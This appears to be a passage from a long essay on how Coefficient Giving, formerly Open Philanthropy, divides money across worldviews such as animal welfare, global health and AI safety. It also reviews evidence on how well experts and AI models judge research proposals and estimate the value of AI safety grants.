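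Coefficient Giving currently works from four worldviews. Global Health and Wellbeing favors measurable gains in people's lives, often among the world's poorest, and relies on evidence and feedback. Global Catastrophic Risk favors preventing unlikely events that could cause extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential. Scientific and Technological Progress favors discoveries and innovations that build on one another. The Animal-Inclusive worldview extends moral concern to other animals. Because a worldview includes a method, choosing between explicit estimates and judgment partly means choosing between worldviews. A funder that backs several worldviews can use both methods.

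### Hens and malaria nets

Karnofsky showed how much can depend on a moral assumption. GiveWell estimated in 2016 that the Against Malaria Foundation saved a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns to change companies' egg buying spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. Karnofsky supposed that each hen gained two years of life that was 25% better, so a dollar produced 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years. On these assumptions, the campaigns produced 10,000 hen-years for the price of one human year.

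Someone who values a hen-year and a human year equally should think the hen welfare campaigns are 10,000 times better than bed nets. If a human year is worth 100 hen-years, the campaigns are still 100 times better. If hens don't suffer in a way that matters, the campaigns do no good. The two causes are equally good only if a human year is worth about 10,000 hen-years, and Karnofsky thought it unlikely that the true ratio was so close to that figure.

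In 2023 Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's global health and wellbeing grantmaking, answered a critic who put the advantage of animal welfare work at about 1,000 times. The figure of 200 hens came from a quick calculation based on the first successes of several American campaigns, and by 2023 the funder had covered many of the strongest opportunities. Staff put the gap for the next dollar within a factor of ten, which they considered well within the margin of error. The disagreement was also partly moral. On Oehlsen's reading, the 1,000-fold figure equated moving one hen to better conditions for 0.85 years with a year of human life.

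### The case for choosing one worldview

Karnofsky took seriously the argument against diversifying. With perfect information, a funder would probably find that some worldviews are much better guides than others. Suppose one worldview has only a 10% chance of being right, but its grants would do 10,000 times as much good as the alternatives if it is. The expected value of those grants is still 1,000 times higher. At a 1% chance it is 100 times higher, so a funder who maximizes expected value should spend all its money on them.

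Risk aversion is a weak reason for a philanthropist to diversify across worldviews. Investors diversify partly because bankruptcy would be especially bad for them, but a philanthropist who backs the wrong worldview loses only the good that the money could have done elsewhere. Karnofsky accepted this and wanted Open Philanthropy to be risk-neutral. He also had a consistency problem, because hits-based giving relies on the same risk neutrality. A funder who backs a research project with a 10% chance of success needs some reason not to bet everything on a worldview with a 10% chance of being right.

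His reason was that he didn't trust the large multiples. For each worldview, some intelligent people knew the arguments and still rejected it, and he could imagine any of several worldviews looking best after more thought. Using something like cluster thinking, he judged the plausible worldviews to be "in the same ballpark" of expected value. He found this uncertainty hard to model formally. A reader who thinks the future matters so much that a 1% chance of affecting it outweighs everything else has no reason to accept his judgment.

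### Ten times the money, twice the good

If the worldviews are roughly comparable, diminishing returns favor splitting the money among them. Karnofsky guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a field such as farm animal welfare or AI risk. Beyond that, he thought spending ten times as much would do only about twice as much good.

A footnote in the version of the essay that Coefficient Giving posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gives an example. The budget is large enough to fund each of ten worldviews up to this point of diminishing returns. With that funding, the best worldview would do 5 units of good and the other nine would do 1 unit each.

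- Spreading the money gives 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 units.
- Putting all of it into the best worldview gives 2 × 5 = 10 units.

Suppose instead that the best worldview is *k* times as good as the others. Spreading gives *k* + 9 units and concentrating gives 2*k*, so concentrating is better only if *k* is greater than 9.

That threshold depends on how quickly returns fall and on the number of worldviews. With ten worldviews, if ten times the money did five times the good, concentrating would do more good whenever the best worldview was more than 2.25 times as good as the others. If returns didn't fall at all, any advantage would be enough. Karnofsky thought cash transfers to the global poor came close to having constant returns. With four worldviews, as Coefficient Giving has now, the threshold is about 5.8 if each tenfold increase in money doubles the good.

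Returns can also change as a field grows. According to Coefficient Giving's letter for 2025, its technical AI safety grants alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, well above the range Karnofsky had in mind for the whole field.

The same footnotes cover the case where the estimates are badly wrong. Suppose one of the ten worldviews, and nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. Spreading the money always funds the valuable one and gives at least 1,008 units. Concentrating has a 10% chance of picking it and gives 2 × (10% × 1,000 + 10% × 0 + 80% × 5) = 208 units on average. Spreading is almost five times as good, but only because the example assumes that the funder's favorite is no likelier than any other worldview to be the valuable one.

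The case for diversification doesn't apply to a gap as large as the one in the 2016 figures for hens and nets. Karnofsky said that the argument holds only for worldviews with reasonably similar expected value, so a funder who believes in a 1,000-fold gap should concentrate its money on the worldview with the higher expected value.

### Agreements, options and track records

Karnofsky's next argument does not require comparing worldviews. He imagined people with different values bargaining behind a veil of ignorance, before any of them knew how much money each would have. They might agree that whoever ends up with far more than the others will fund everybody's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns.

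Suppose one of ten such people, chosen at random, will receive a fortune. If the winner spends all of it on their own cause, that cause gets 2 units of good and the rest get none, so each person can expect 0.2 units for their cause. If the winner shares it equally, each cause gets 1 unit for certain. Sharing halves what the winner achieves for their own cause, but before the draw everyone does better in expectation.

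This agreement is hypothetical, and its result depends on who takes part. Adding an eleventh person takes money from the other ten, and the argument includes no rule for which worldviews deserve a place. Karnofsky offered the argument as a rough outline, and Coefficient Giving's 2025 statement leaves it out.

Karnofsky also listed practical benefits. Staff who already know a field can quickly spend more there if the funder changes its mind, and he had recently changed his own on several important issues. A funder with several causes can also advise donors who have different values and learn more about its own judgment. If it backs ten unrelated causes with a 10% chance of success each, it has a 65% chance of at least one hit, while a funder that backs one such cause will probably have none. Karnofsky thought this last benefit was limited because the same people and the same kind of reasoning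 were behind every bet.

These benefits justify keeping some presence in each cause, but they are little help in deciding how large its budget should be. According to Karnofsky, most of the benefit of staffing a cause came from one full-time person with part-time help from one to three others. He also thought diversification made little sense for someone giving $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident in one cause.

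### Values without a common unit

In 2016 Karnofsky raised the possibility that the good done under two worldviews is incommensurable, meaning that no single scale can measure both. He raised it mainly as a doubt about his own expected-value argument, but Coefficient Giving now calls it the most compelling reason to diversify.

Averaging over moral views doesn't avoid the problem, because the result can depend on the unit of value. Suppose a funder considers two moral views equally likely. A year of human life is worth 100 hen-years on the first view and a million on the second. As in the 2016 figures, the campaigns produce 10,000 hen-years for the price of one human year.

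- Measured in human years, a hen-year is worth either 0.01 or 0.000001, which average about 0.005. The campaigns then produce the equivalent of 50 human years, so they look 50 times better than nets.
- Measured in hen-years, a human year is worth either 100 or 1,000,000, which average about 500,000. The nets then look 50 times better than the campaigns.

The facts about the hens and the nets are the same with either unit, so the answer depends on which unit is chosen, and the two views don't determine which is right.

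Some philosophers think there is a common scale for comparing value across moral theories. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe the question as deeply controversial. One of their examples pairs a theory that only permits or forbids actions with one that only ranks outcomes as better or worse. It is hard to see what unit of value the two could share.

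Coefficient Giving rejects using the value of saving a human life today as a common currency. It thinks that two worldviews, one built on reciprocity and social bonds and the other on adding up welfare, differ in what kind of thing they value as well as how much they value it. So it generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview. It concedes that this philosophical position is controversial and that the resulting allocation will not maximize good by any single standard.

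Coefficient Giving says that diminishing returns could justify spreading money across worldviews even if they could be compared on a common scale. But it might stop diversifying if it came to believe that one worldview overwhelmingly dominated.

### What this does for speculative research

Worldview diversification gives alignment research its own budget, so it doesn't have to do more good than malaria nets on a single measure. When staff considered Resolution's $160 million grant, they only needed to show that it was a good use of the money set aside for catastrophic risks.

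The reasons for having such a budget can be short. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, gave two examples in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, an interview with Smith (2026). He recalled that the funder had supported AI safety work to address a low-probability outcome with very large stakes. He said it supports farm animal welfare because, if animals matter morally, the way people treat them is a huge and neglected problem. Neither reason determines how much money the cause should get.

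Some speculative projects are still compared with bed nets. The lead scanner and the tuberculosis trial were for global health, so they had to meet the same standard as other health grants. Vaccine research could serve either global health or protection against catastrophic pandemics, and the standard it must meet could depend on which budget funds it.

Diversification also doesn't help staff choose between Resolution and another research group. They still have to rely on reviewers, track records and whatever estimates they can make. A weak field can keep its budget for years if the worldview behind it stays plausible, since bad results from a particular set of grants don't by themselves make the worldview less credible.

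There is also no formula for the size of each budget. In 2016 Open Philanthropy funded each cause until returns seemed to fall sharply, or until the money could clearly do more elsewhere, and it had enough money for nearly every grant that staff thought was strong. Coefficient Giving's letter for 2025 says that funding now falls well short of the opportunities and that some budget choices between worldviews are still zero-sum. But nearly every fund has more money in 2026, and Berger wants staff to focus less on marginal trade-offs and more on building ambitious projects.

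Splitting the money inside one organization also leaves a research group dependent on that organization's judgment. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that people in separate organizations hedge against each other's mistakes better than the same people in one office. He runs a philanthropy advisory business and a fund, and says readers should discount his view for that reason. He acknowledges that new funders would be less experienced at first, and that with more independent funders, a harmful project is more likely to find one that will pay for it. He thinks a handful of large funders who share information would keep that second risk small.

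### Fixed budgets and missed trades

A funder that refuses to compare hens with people still implies a comparison by where it stops spending on each. Sempere's *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) showed that fixed yearly budgets can make these implied comparisons contradict each other.

Suppose a funder gives nets and hen campaigns the same budgets every year, and that the opportunities change as follows (the figures are invented).

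| | What $1 million more, or less, would change for nets | What $1 million more, or less, would change for hens |
|---|---|---|
| This year | 12,000 human years | 20 million hen-years |
| Next year | 8,000 human years | 30 million hen-years |

This year the funder spends $1 million on the hens instead of buying 12,000 human years, which implies that a human year is worth less than about 1,700 hen-years. Next year it spends $1 million on the nets instead of buying 30 million hen-years, which implies that a human year is worth more than 3,750 hen-years, so no exchange rate fits both decisions.

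The inconsistency reduces how much good the funder does. If the funder moved $1 million from the hen budget to the nets budget this year and moved it back next year, it would gain 4,000 human years and 10 million hen-years. The result would be better by each worldview's own standards, so the gain doesn't depend on how the funder compares people with hens.

Sempere suggests either letting the worldviews trade, or estimating how much progress in one cause is worth in terms of another and using that rate every year. He prefers estimation, because a negotiated rate would depend on arbitrary things such as who bargained harder. He worked at an organization that develops such estimates. He admits that estimation is very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future, though he thinks improving it would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions.

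The loan in the example works because we know what next year's opportunities will be. A real funder would have to guess, and if the hen campaigns had no better opportunities next year, they would gain nothing from lending. Frequent budget changes have drawbacks too. Oehlsen said that Open Philanthropy wanted to give program staff plenty of notice before any change in allocation. Those are good reasons to trade less often, but a funder that can see a large gain should still take it.

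Sempere quotes a 2017 post in which Open Philanthropy considered such cases and found a principle for "outlier opportunities" intuitively appealing. Under this principle, a funder should make a grant if it would do a huge and unusual amount of good by one worldview while sacrificing only a modest, ordinary amount by another. Sempere considers this an inelegant substitute for consistent exchange rates. It would allow the largest trades that would otherwise be missed and ignore the small ones, which may be all that is practical when nobody knows the rates.

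As of 2023, Open Philanthropy was unsure whether it should be trying to equalize returns between animal and human work.

### Letting worldviews bargain

Kaczmarek and colleagues try to keep the split between worldviews while allowing trades among them. They point out that philanthropists distribute billions of dollars by something like proportional splitting, although no earlier theory of moral uncertainty supports it. Under the most popular theory, a donor should maximize expected value across moral views, which usually means choosing one cause. In their example, a donor is 60% confident in a theory on which a dollar for deworming children does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% confident in a theory on which the reverse is true. A dollar for deworming is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and a dollar for soup kitchens is worth 2.6, so all the money goes to deworming.

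Under their alternative, the donor imagines a representative for each theory and gives each a share of the money in proportion to the donor's confidence in that theory. The representatives spend their shares as they like, unless they can make a deal that both prefer. Here they can't, so 60% of the money goes to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens.

In another example, one representative wants more births and the other wants fewer. If each spends half the money, their efforts cancel out and both score zero. Each also thinks malaria nets do 30% as much good per dollar as their own favorite cause. If they put all the money into nets, both score 3, so they agree to do that.

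When several deals are possible, Kaczmarek and colleagues choose the one that maximizes the product of the two representatives' gains over having no deal. Multiplying all of one theory's values by ten multiplies every product by ten, so it doesn't change which deal wins. A worldview therefore can't get the whole budget just by assigning astronomical values to outcomes, and the funder doesn't need an exchange rate between theories.

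An earlier paper by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), is less favorable to this kind of bargaining. It considers a donor torn between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare, with no diminishing returns. Their version of bargaining can recommend splitting the money, but it rates as equally good a lottery that gives the whole sum to one cause, with odds that match the donor's confidence in each view. They doubt that people who want to split the money would find the lottery equally acceptable.

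The answer can also depend on how many decisions the donor considers at once. Suppose one theory gives great weight to the first of two choices and little to the second, while the other theory does the reverse. Each choice may come down to a coin toss if the two are considered separately, whereas considering them together lets each theory determine the choice to which it gives more weight. A funder could therefore get different results from bargaining over one year's budget than from bargaining over ten years' budgets. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected value.

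### Modeling the returns directly

If diminishing returns are the reason to spread the money, a funder could estimate them and use the estimates to set the split. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, a forum post, shows that a funder who maximizes expected value should back only the cause that looks best if returns don't diminish, and otherwise should divide the money so that the last dollar spent on each cause does equal good.

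This improves on both options in Karnofsky's example. The table uses his ten worldviews, his guess that ten times the money does twice the good, and the added assumption that returns fall at the same rate at every scale.

| How many times as good the best worldview is | Good done by an equal split | Good done by backing only the best | Good done by the ideal split | Best worldview's share in the ideal split |
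|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 4 | 11.2 | 23% |
| 5 | 14 | 10 | 15.7 | 53% |
| 9 | 18 | 18 | 22.6 | 72% |
| 20 | 29 | 40 | 43.4 | 89% |
| 100 | 109 | 200 | 201.7 | 99% |

In Karnofsky's case, the ideal split does 12% more good than an equal one. It also avoids an abrupt switch from spreading money across worldviews to concentrating it on one when the advantage passes nine. Past that point, the best worldview gets most of the money, and the others still get a little because their first few grants are so good.

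The ideal share depends heavily on the advantage in the table's first column, which is hard to estimate. The share rises from 23% to 89% as the advantage rises from 2 to 20, and Oehlsen's team regarded a tenfold gap between animal and human work as within the margin of error. If Coefficient Giving is right that some worldviews cannot be measured on a common scale, the advantage has no correct value. A critic can reply that the funder's allocation still implies one. Under the table's assumptions, a funder that gives one worldview 53% of its money is acting as if that worldview were five times as good as each of the others, and would do well to ask whether it believes that.

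## How well experts pick research

Worldview diversification divides the money into budgets, but someone still has to choose the grants within each one. Hits-based giving mostly leaves that choice to informed judgment, so its results depend on how good the judgment is. Experts could be good at predicting whether a grantee will reach its milestones, such as hiring a team by a certain date. They could also be good at rejecting weak proposals, or at spotting the rare project that will succeed on a huge scale. Hits-based giving relies most on this last ability, which is also the hardest to test. Most of the evidence is about the other two.

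### Predicting milestones

Open Philanthropy's internal grant write-ups had an optional section for predictions, each with a probability and a date. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) checked how they turned out. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions. Just under half had come due, and staff had scored 743 of those as true or false. One prediction was a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by the start of 2018. Another was a 20% chance that by July 2022 somebody would run a human challenge trial of a COVID-19 vaccine, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

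Staff forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities roughly matched how often events happened. Events they rated at 10% or less came true 12% of the time, against an average forecast of 6%. The main exception was events they thought more than 90% likely, which happened only slightly more than half the time. That group contained just eight scored predictions, so presumably five came true. If each had a 95% chance, three or more of the eight would fail less than 1% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation unless several of the predictions depended on the same event.

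A forecaster choosing grants needs good calibration and also resolution, which is the ability to separate events that will happen from events that won't. Someone who gives every stock a 50% chance of rising next month may be perfectly calibrated without knowing which one to buy.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff averaged 0.217. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, got 0.21, though on different questions.

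The score splits into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base rate × (1 − base rate)

About 51% of the events happened, so the last term is 0.25. Resolution was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, which leaves a calibration error of only about 0.004. Staff would have got the same resolution by sorting their predictions into two equal groups, with 70% coming true in one and 32% in the other. They could tell likely events from unlikely ones, but not very well. Prieto relays a colleague's explanation that people can become well calibrated just by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, while resolution takes research. Staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes.

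The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and may have chosen easy events or resolved ambiguous cases generously. Another 487 predictions were overdue, mostly because staff waited to score them until a grant came up for renewal, so the scored ones weren't a random sample. Some predictions were also about opinions, such as an 80% chance that staff would want to renew the grant, or a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think the grantee's work "very good" after two years. Getting these right shows that staff can predict their own and their advisers' opinions, but not that they can predict whether the work is good.

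GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports a similar pattern. GiveWell's researchers made 660 forecasts about grants between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had results. Unlikely events happened somewhat more often than forecast, and likely events somewhat less often. For example, events in the 10–20% range had an average forecast of 17% and happened 25% of the time. GiveWell didn't publish a Brier score, so readers can't compare its resolution with Open Philanthropy's.

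GiveWell also found that its staff and grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. In January 2022, its researchers gave a 60% chance that their best estimate for a program of water chlorine dispensers would be at least six to eight times as good as cash by April 2023. They hadn't updated the estimate by then because they didn't have enough new data. GiveWell has since posted some of its questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site where outsiders can forecast the same events.

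Grant staff can evidently predict near-term events a little better than chance. About half of Open Philanthropy's predictions were about events no more than two years away, and only 13% were about events four or more years away. But a research group can hire and publish on schedule while working on the wrong problem.

### What review scores predict

Science agencies have much more data on the quality of the research itself. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks panels of scientists to score grant applications. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, compared these scores with the results of more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse produced 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. The pattern held after they controlled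 for each applicant's publications, past grants and institution, so the reviewers added information that a funder couldn't have got from a résumé.

The scores predicted high-impact papers better than they predicted the number of papers, which is some of the best evidence that experts can recognize unusually good work in advance. But citations are an imperfect measure of how much good a paper does, and a paper can be highly cited because its subject is fashionable.

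Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They looked only at the 102,740 grants that scored in the top 20%, because NIH often has money for only about a tenth of applications and the hard decisions are near the top. Within that group, the scores poorly distinguished productive grants from unproductive ones.

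Both findings can be true, because with 100,000 grants researchers can detect an average difference too small to help much in choosing between two applications. Suppose, for illustration, that two-thirds of grants earn between one-third and three times the typical number of citations. If grants that score one standard deviation better get 15% more citations on average, the better-scored of two grants will get more citations only about 54% of the time.

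Reviewers may also disagree about what deserves a good score. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low Agreement among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. On average, two ratings of the same application were no more alike than two ratings of different applications. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, some after revision, so the reviewers might have agreed more if the set had included some bad ones.

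Low agreement among experts limits how accurate they can be. If two reviewers disagree about which of two proposals is better, one of them is wrong, so reviewers who disagree 40% of the time are wrong at least 20% of the time on average. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because reviewers who trained in the same places and believe the same theory can all be wrong.

None of these studies tests how well panels reject bad proposals, because rejected projects often never happen and so leave no results to compare. Panels are plausibly better at this than at ranking good proposals. Fang and Casadevall have argued elsewhere for a lottery among applications that pass an initial review, which would make sense if reviewers can weed out weak work but can't reliably rank the rest.

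### Backing people and companies

A funder can avoid some of these choices by picking scientists and letting them decide what to work on. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American medical charity, appoints scientists for several years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. NIH grants come with shorter review cycles and more closely defined projects. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with similarly accomplished scientists funded by NIH. They estimated that the HHMI program led its scientists to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than their least-cited paper from before the appointment.

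Supporters of hits-based giving would hope to see this pattern of more big successes and more flops. But it is evidence about how to fund people more than about how to pick them, because the comparison tries to hold the scientists' ability constant so that any difference comes from the terms of the funding. If HHMI's reviewers also saw promise that didn't show up in publication records, some of the gain came from good selection, and the data can't separate that from the effect of the funding terms.

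Venture investors can check their choices against the eventual returns. Kerr and colleagues compared those returns with the scores that partners at one large, successful venture firm gave companies when they first invested. The correlation was only about 0.1, so the scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in returns.

The firm had already turned down most of the companies it considered, so this result doesn't show whether its partners could recognize a bad company. It does suggest they couldn't tell which of their chosen companies would be the big winners. One firm's record is weak evidence, and when a few companies produce most of the money, one or two surprises can change the correlation a lot. Still, the partners were experienced and had their own money at stake.

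### Alignment researchers judging proposals

The closest evidence for alignment research comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which compared AI models' judgments of AI safety research proposals with those of human researchers. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety rated 135 short proposals written by an AI model. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs. *TASTE* then measured how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same one of two proposals, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

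| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All preferences | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't help overall. Agreement was clearly better than chance only in the 65 of 353 post-discussion comparisons where researchers were strongly confident. By the arithmetic above, 53% agreement means the researchers' initial preferences were right at most about 76% of the time, and possibly much less often.

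For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimated that other researchers would agree with that preference 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had seen both proposals, so they drew a score for each at random from people who hadn't discussed it with the first researcher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

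When one researcher is sure that one proposal is much better than another, others usually agree. If agreement is evidence of good judgment, this gives some support to the idea that experts can weed out weak proposals. But Baig and colleagues selected these pairs of proposals using rules they knew would raise agreement, and a funder also has to decide about the other proposals.

They also recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 23% of them, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. More careful reading would fix the misreadings, but researchers may keep disagreeing about whether a technique will work until somebody tries it.

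Real grantmakers may do better. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, which matches the schedule in the paper. The researchers also saw no names or track records, and the proposals, all from a single AI model, may have been more alike in quality than real applications. But Open Philanthropy's much longer review of MIRI still left its reviewers divided.

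An informal trial in the same paper shows how far careful readers can disagree. In December 2025 the team had an AI system write 40 proposals, chose the two they thought were best, and entered them in a real selection round without telling the people who ran it. The other entries came from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Nobody noticed that an AI had written the two proposals. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

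Judgments of people may be a little more consistent. MATS is a fellowship that pairs about 120 new AI safety researchers with mentors in each round. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports on an optional exercise in which applicants evaluate an imaginary research direction. Among the 393 applicants who took it, an applicant whom a mentor later ranked as someone they would take scored higher than one whom no mentor ranked in 63% of comparisons. The figure was almost the same for an overall score based on each applicant's skills and experience. Mentors ranked 47% of applicants in the top tier of the test and 12% of those in the bottom tier. However, mentors seem to have known the test results, so some of the agreement may be because they relied on the test. MATS was also predicting mentors' opinions, and would have to follow the fellows for years to find out whether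 the test identifies good researchers.

### Tests with a measurable result

The AI models did worse than the humans on *TASTE*. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the others ranged from 41% to 59%. Some models changed their answer depending on which proposal they saw first. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. These results are hard to interpret because the answer counted as correct in each case is one confident researcher's preference, so a model with better judgment than that researcher would lose points whenever the two disagreed.

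Tests that score results avoid this problem, and experts look less impressive on them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each participant designed a series of experiments, which a separate AI system ran. The best model, Opus 5.5, could match the best expert attempt on each problem with less than half the computing power, an advantage of 2.3 times (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

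In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours developing ways to train ten problems out of a model. Existing tests can measure these problems, which include deception and flattery. The researchers' methods did worse than the best ones that AI agents found, and giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't help.

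Neither experiment tested whether people can choose a research problem worth funding. Sherburn fixed the problems in advance, and Chen and colleagues compared the agents' best method with what people could do in a day. But in both experiments, experts made research choices that could be checked, and their choices were not the best available. Chen and colleagues say that tasks such as overseeing systems more capable than their overseers are much harder to check, and a funder of alignment research may care most about those tasks.

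### Spotting the rare success

A funder who hopes to find the next Green Revolution is forecasting ten or twenty years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it very hard to learn from the record how accurate such forecasts have been. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that automation would advance by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and researchers usually had no baseline, such as the guesses of ordinary educated people at the time, to show whether a correct forecast had been difficult.

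The psychologist Philip Tetlock has done some of the best research on expert forecasts. In the 1980s and 1990s he asked experts about political events up to 25 years ahead, but when he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Tetlock and colleagues returned to the long-range forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). They found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. So expertise can help with some long-range questions. Muehlhauser doubted how closely even Tetlock's questions resembled those a grantmaker faces.

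Expert judgment can be worth paying for even if experts aren't very good at spotting hits. Suppose a funder can afford 100 grants and has 1,000 proposals, ten of which would be enormous successes. Choosing at random would find one success on average. If the funder's staff can find three, they do three times as much good, even though 97 of the grants still fail. Li and Agha's results suggest that experts have some of this ability, and the venture firm's scores suggest that it may be slight.

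But the funder would have trouble finding out whether its staff had this ability. Without it, the staff would still have about an 8% chance of three or more successes in 100 grants. If they could triple the success rate, they would have a 19% chance of one success or none. With 500 grants, the funder would expect 15 successes if its staff had the ability and five if they didn't, which is usually enough to tell the difference.

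Coefficient Giving has made more than enough grants for such a test, but it would also need to know which ones were enormous successes, and that can take decades to become clear. It would also need to know how often the proposals it turned down would have succeeded. The example assumes 1%, but no funder knows the real rate. A funder could start to estimate it by funding a few randomly chosen proposals that pass a first review, and following them for as long as it follows the ones its staff chose.

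## Attempts to put numbers on AI safety grants

A funder can ask informed people what its past grants were worth instead of waiting decades to count the successes. For *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), Sempere asked six researchers to value nine grants. The grants included $1.1 million for research at UC Berkeley, $150,000 for a MIRI retraining program, and about $430,000 through Oxford University to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) for research on the global politics of AI. The researchers were friends and colleagues of Sempere who knew something about AI safety and whose judgment he trusted.

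### One researcher, two answers

Sempere asked participants for relative value estimates, which state how many times as valuable one grant is as another. Participants gave each estimate as a range that they were 90% sure contained the true ratio. They were valuing the grant, not the project it funded, so a grant might be worth very little if the project would have found money elsewhere.

Each participant was supposed to value the grants by two methods. In one, an app showed them pairs of grants, asked how many times more valuable one was than the other, and combined their answers, which might be inconsistent, into a single scale. In the other, they sorted the grants into groups, compared each with a reference grant in its group, and compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano. One participant called this painful.

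Five of the six used both methods, and in 19 of 45 cases a researcher's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap. For one researcher, this happened on six of nine grants. Two equally wide 90% ranges with independent errors should fail to overlap only about 2% of the time. For this to happen 42% of the time, the ranges would have to be nearly three times too narrow on a logarithmic scale. The app handled grants with negative value badly, which probably explains some of the cases. Sempere also thought that some people had estimated a grant's expected value instead of the value it turned out to have. That would make the ranges narrower, but a person who does it both times should still give ranges that overlap.

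The researchers attributed most of the value to one or two grants. Before the group discussed the grants, one researcher attributed 71% of the total value to the Oxford grant and 21% to scholarships for two students, which left 8% for the other seven. The Oxford grant received less than 11% of the money. Hits-based funders expect this pattern, but these figures were opinions about impact, and the researchers may have expected a few grants to dominate before they looked at any.

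About a month later, most of the group met for an hour, discussed their disagreements and made new estimates. Their ranges now mostly overlapped, but ranges can overlap even when researchers still disagree widely. For the Oxford grant, on a scale where the nine grants add up to about 100, one researcher's range was 0.1 to 1,000, which overlaps with almost anything. A second researcher gave −16 to 54 and a third gave 48 to 90. Those two ranges overlap, although the second researcher thought the grant might have done harm and the third was confident that it was worth about half the total or more.

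Sempere thinks participants may have converged because they learned the same facts, or because of social pressure. They might also have deferred to whoever knew each grant best, which could improve the estimates. He treats the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy. It may be weaker still, since he chose all the participants and gave them a briefing that included his own opinions of the grants. He suggested having a separate group value the grants independently. That would rule out social pressure within the group, though two groups from the same small field could still share a mistaken belief about AI.

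The experiment took 20 to 40 hours, or about three to five hours per grant. Dewey alone had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research in 2016. Sempere guessed that one or two full-time staff could use this method to value every grant in the effective altruism community each year, but for important decisions he recommended modeling how a grant is supposed to work.

### GovAI, step by step

Sempere gave an example of such a model in the same post. It uses an absolute unit, the basis point of existential risk, defined as a 0.01 percentage point change in the probability of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. In the model, GovAI reduces the risk only if DeepMind builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Britain before 2030, and GovAI's influence there makes a good outcome more likely. He first guessed a single value for each step, then replaced these with ranges.

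| Step | Single guess | Range | Average of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1–30% | 9% |
| It happens in Britain, if so | 30% | 10–50% | 25% |
| DeepMind builds it, if so | 90% | 80–100% | 89% |
| GovAI raises the chance that it goes well | 5 points, from 50% to 55% | 0.1–10 points | 2.6 points |
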